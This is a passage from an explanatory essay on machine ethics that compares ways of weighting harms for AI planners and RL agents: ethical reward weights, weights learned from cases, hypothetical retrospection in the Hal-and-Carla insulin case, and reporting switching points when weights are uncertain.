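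The comparison with the self-adjusting weight is fairer, and it shows only a small difference. The difference was much larger in a second task, which penalized cutting too much wood. The two agents scored about the same there, but the agent with the budget had more than one violation in 10% of episodes and the agent with the self-adjusting weight in 55%. Each method had only three training runs per setting, though, and one run in that task collapsed. I find the algebra more convincing than the experiment, which involves a single game.

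Sedlár's finite tropical semiring already provides such a budget for a planner whose actions each have one outcome. The difficulty arises when a plan has several possible outcomes and the designer averages them before applying the limit.

### A weight large enough to guarantee priority

Some researchers calculate a weight instead of asking people for one. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, start with an agent that has a task of its own and a separate reward for ethical behaviour. They look for a weight on the ethical reward that is large enough to make every optimal policy ethical. (A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation.)

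*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates their main result. If at least one ethical policy exists, then for some weight w, every policy that maximizes

task reward + w × ethical reward

is the best for the task among the ethical ones.

A delivery robot can take 20 minutes and hurt nobody, take 12 minutes and cause one bruise, or take 5 minutes and cause three bruises. If it minimizes minutes plus w times bruises, the plans score 20, 12 + w and 5 + 3w. It chooses the plan with three bruises when w is below 3.5, the plan with one bruise when w is between 3.5 and 8, and the harmless plan when w is above 8. In general, for the robot to choose a harmless plan, w has to exceed the largest number of minutes per bruise that any harmful plan saves over the fastest harmless one, which is finite if there are finitely many plans.

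The weight of 8 depends on which shortcuts the building offers, so it doesn't mean that a bruise is as bad as eight minutes' delay. If someone opens a door that allows a 2-minute delivery with one bruise, w has to exceed 18, even though a bruise is no worse than before. This method turns a priority the designer has already chosen into a number. It doesn't help with the three-plan example, where every plan causes harm, and it can't determine how many disclosures are as bad as a fracture, because the designer has to put that into the ethical reward beforehand.

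The original calculation is also slow. Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, reports that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had to shrink one of their test cases, a game in which efficient agents should help inefficient ones to survive, to a 3 × 4 grid with two agents. Mayoral-Macau's successor method has three steps:

1. Train a reference policy that gives the ethical objective complete priority, without using a weighted sum.
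2. Search for a weight, as small as possible, at which agents learn to behave as ethically as the reference policy.
3. Use that weight in the environment where other people will train their agents.

He reports promising early results with five agents, limited vision and a map of the original size. But the search is approximate, so it doesn't come with the same guarantee.

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many systems similarly add ethics as one more reward beside profit or efficiency. It recommends treating this technique as established and working on how to represent ethics in those rewards. That seems right, since a guarantee that the agent will maximize the ethical reward is useful only to the extent that the reward represents ethics well. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the rewards in a list to make ethical trade-offs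 explicit.

### Learning weights from cases

People often find it easier to judge a case than to assign a weight, so in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024) propose inferring the weights from cases with known verdicts. They start from a common philosophical view that facts count for or against an action with some strength, and that the right action has the strongest overall support.

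In their example, you promised your mother you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece would like it. The promise counts 2 in favor of eating it, and your pleasure counts another 2. Your niece's hunger counts 3 in favor of giving it to her and her pleasure counts 2, but she stole a toy earlier, which counts 3 against rewarding her. Eating the cake scores 2 + 2 = 4 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, so you should eat it.

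Now suppose that your mother releases you from the promise and your niece sincerely regrets the theft. The release cancels the promise completely, and the regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the verdict reverses. The default weights of the reasons do not change. This is more flexible than giving each damage statement a fixed weight, because one fact can change how much another counts.

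A program learns the weights by starting with ten guessed sets and checking how many known verdicts each set reproduces. It keeps the better sets, combines parts of them, makes random changes and repeats this for 100 generations. Alcaraz and colleagues trained it on 200 cases and tested it on 300 others. With 50 relevant facts, it predicted roughly 90% or more of the verdicts correctly, even when 40% of the training cases had random verdicts.

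When the researchers gave every fact a weight of 2.5 instead of learning the weights, their program still got 62% to 73% of the verdicts right, depending on the formula for combining weights. Knowing which facts count for and against an action was therefore enough to get most verdicts right. The researchers conclude that good weights account for about 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but the averages they report differ by only about 22 to 28 points.

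However, the researchers tested the program on randomly generated networks of reasons and computed the "correct" verdicts with the same kind of formulas that the program used. The results therefore indicate that the program can recover weights when verdicts come from weighing reasons, but they aren't evidence that people's moral judgments work this way. Alcaraz and colleagues say that the system isn't ready for real use.

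Cases also narrow the weights only to a range. Suppose people choose P2 from the three plans. If they are adding up harms, their choice implies that f is above 6 and d is above 2, but f could be 7 or 700. More cases narrow the range, and close calls narrow it most. A learning program that returns f = 10 has picked one number from a range that may contain many equally good ones, so the designer should ask for the whole range.

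In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) also attach weights to arguments and use them to derive how strongly one argument attacks another.

### Choosing by hypothetical retrospection

Another way to choose is to imagine looking back on the decision from each of its possible outcomes. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this hypothetical retrospection. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner based on it. The planner first finds the undominated policies, then compares them by the arguments people could make afterwards.

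Suppose a company can make a beauty product or try to develop a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, one can object afterwards that it missed a good chance to save lives. If it tries to develop the drug and fails, the same objection doesn't apply, because the attempt was reasonable given what the company knew. In the planner, an outcome of one policy is open to objection under a moral theory if two things are true:

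- The other policy has a possible outcome that is better according to the theory.
- The other policy was also better in expectation according to the theory.

A policy's "non-acceptability" is roughly the probability that it leads to an outcome open to objection, summed over the moral theories under consideration. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest total. The designer can also rank the theories, so that an objection based on a lower-ranked theory doesn't count against a policy that is better under a higher-ranked one.

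Kolker and colleagues test the planner on a well-known case. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to take it, and she may need it herself. In the small version of the case, Hal has a 16% chance of survival if he waits. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.5 if he steals and 0.84 if he waits.

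Suppose the planner gives equal rank to a theory that counts deaths and a theory that forbids theft. Waiting is open to objection whenever Hal dies, so its non-acceptability is 0.84. Stealing is open to objection in every outcome because it breaks the rule against theft, so its non-acceptability is 1. The planner therefore chooses waiting, although it leads to more expected deaths.

The experiments use a longer version with ten-minute steps, in which Hal has to reach Carla's house and search it. They also treat Hal's life and Carla's life as separate theories. The losses below are expected values on a scale the researchers set.

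| Theories and their ranks | Choice | Hal's loss | Carla's loss | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 8.93 | 1.10 | 0.109 |
| Hal first | steal | 8.93 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Carla first | wait | 10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft, all equal | steal | 8.93 | 1.10 | 0.237 |

Ranking Carla first reverses the choice, because any risk to her then outweighs every benefit to Hal. A weighted sum would be almost as sensitive to the weights. If we compare only these two policies and weight both lives equally, stealing has a total loss of 10.03 and waiting 10.21. Stealing reduces Hal's loss by 1.28 units and increases Carla's by 1.10, so waiting becomes the better choice once Carla's loss has about 16% more weight than Hal's. Someone who thinks that Hal has no right to shift his risk to Carla might easily give her loss that much extra weight.

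Kolker and colleagues object to putting all outcomes on one scale because doing so can make ten injuries equal to one death. But counting objections ignores the size of each harm, which can be a much worse problem. Suppose one plan is certain to cause a bruise and another has a 99% chance of causing a fracture. If avoiding bruises and avoiding fractures are separate theories of equal rank, the first plan has a non-acceptability of 1 and the second 0.99, so the planner chooses the second. A designer can prevent this by ranking fractures higher or by putting both harms into one theory with weights, but otherwise the method treats every objection as equally serious.

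In the three-plan example, where nothing is uncertain, each plan is open to objection for the one kind of harm it causes, and all three tie.

The planner is also slow on large problems. The insulin experiments took less than a tenth of a second, but they involved only 286 combinations of state and time, and the researchers expect the time to grow exponentially. They considered keeping only the policies that are best under some choice of weights, but noted that this smaller set may not contain the policy that retrospection would choose. A policy like (6, 6) could be lost this way.

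### Reporting a result when the weights are uncertain

If a designer reports only that P2 has a damage score of 6, readers can't tell how easily the best plan could change. The simplest addition to the report is a switching point for each weight, which is the value at which another plan becomes the best if the other weights stay the same.

| Harm | Weight used | P2 stays best while the weight is | Plan that takes over |
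|---|---|---|---|
| fracture | 10 | above 6 | P1 |
| bruise | 1 | below 1.5 | P3 |
| disclosure | 3 | above 2 | P3 |

These switching points are easier to discuss than the weights. Few people can say whether a disclosure is exactly three times as bad as a bruise, but many have a view on whether it is worse than two bruises. If everyone involved agrees that a disclosure is worse than two bruises and a fracture is worse than six, they can choose P2 without agreeing on any weights.

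Changing one weight at a time makes the result look more secure than it is. If the weight of a bruise rises to 1.25 and the weight of a disclosure falls to 2.4, P2 scores 7.5 and P3 scores 7.2, so P3 becomes the best plan, though neither change alone would be enough. If each of the three weights could be too high or too low by the same factor, P2 is sure to stay best only if that factor is below √1.5, or about 1.22. Many of the disability weights that researchers have compared between countries differ by more than that.

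If the designer uses ranges for the weights instead of single values, they can report which plans are best for at least some weights in those ranges. Suppose a bruise counts 1, a fracture (f) between 8 and 16, and a disclosure (d) between 1 and 5. P1 is never best, because f would have to be below 6. P2 is best if d is above 2, and P3 is best if d is below 2. Another survey about fractures therefore wouldn't help the designer choose, but one about disclosures could settle the choice. P2 is best over three quarters of the range for d, which amounts to a 75% probability that P2 is best only if every value in the range is equally likely.

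The designer should compare two plans by scoring both with the same weights each time, rather than by comparing their ranges of scores. For example, a plan that causes a fracture and a bruise is worse than one that causes only the fracture, whatever weight a fracture is given, even though the two plans' ranges overlap.

A planner doesn't have to run again for every combination of weights. It can carry the letters f and d through the backward calculation, much as Batz and colleagues leave the length of the skiing trip and the price of the skis as letters. The result for the three plans is

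f ⊕ 6 ⊕ 3d,

which is the smallest of f, 6 and 3d. This formula contains every switching point. In larger problems it has one term for each undominated combination of harms, so the planner can calculate the undominated set once and let people try different weights afterwards. The set may be long, but it also preserves compromise plans that no weights select.

Averaging uncertain weights can select a different plan depending on the unit. Suppose a disclosure is equally likely to be as bad as one bruise or as bad as five. Measured in bruises, its average weight is 3, so P2 scores 6 and P3 scores 9. Measured in disclosures, a bruise weighs either 1 or 0.2, with an average of 0.6, so P2 scores 3.6 and P3 scores 3. Averaging therefore selects P2 in bruises and P3 in disclosures. If a fracture is as bad as ten bruises, P1 loses in both units. A designer who wants to average has to justify choosing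 one harm rather than the other as the fixed unit.

Minimizing the largest possible regret has the same problem. A plan's regret is the difference between its score and the best score available under the true weights. If d is between 1 and 5, P2's largest regret is 3 bruises (when d is 1) and P3's is 9 bruises (when d is 5). Measured in disclosures, P2's largest regret is 3 and P3's is 1.8, so the ranking of the two plans reverses.

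Comparing plans by regret reveals another weakness of listing only the plans that are best under some weights. Take (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) again, and scale the two weights so that they add up to 1. If each weight can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, each extreme plan has a largest regret of 7 − 3 = 4, while the compromise (6, 6), which is never the best plan, has a largest regret of 6 − 3 = 3. This result depends on the scaling, and a designer who measures everything in units of one harm may get a different answer, but it is still a good reason to show the compromise to whoever makes the final choice.

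The report should also state which conclusions depend on the rule for combining harms. For the three plans, a designer could write:

P2 has the lowest total if a fracture is worse than six bruises and a disclosure is worse than two bruises. It also has the mildest worst harm as long as a bruise is milder than a fracture or a disclosure. If preventing any bruise takes priority over preventing disclosures, P3 is better. If the three harms have no common measure, none of the plans is ruled out.
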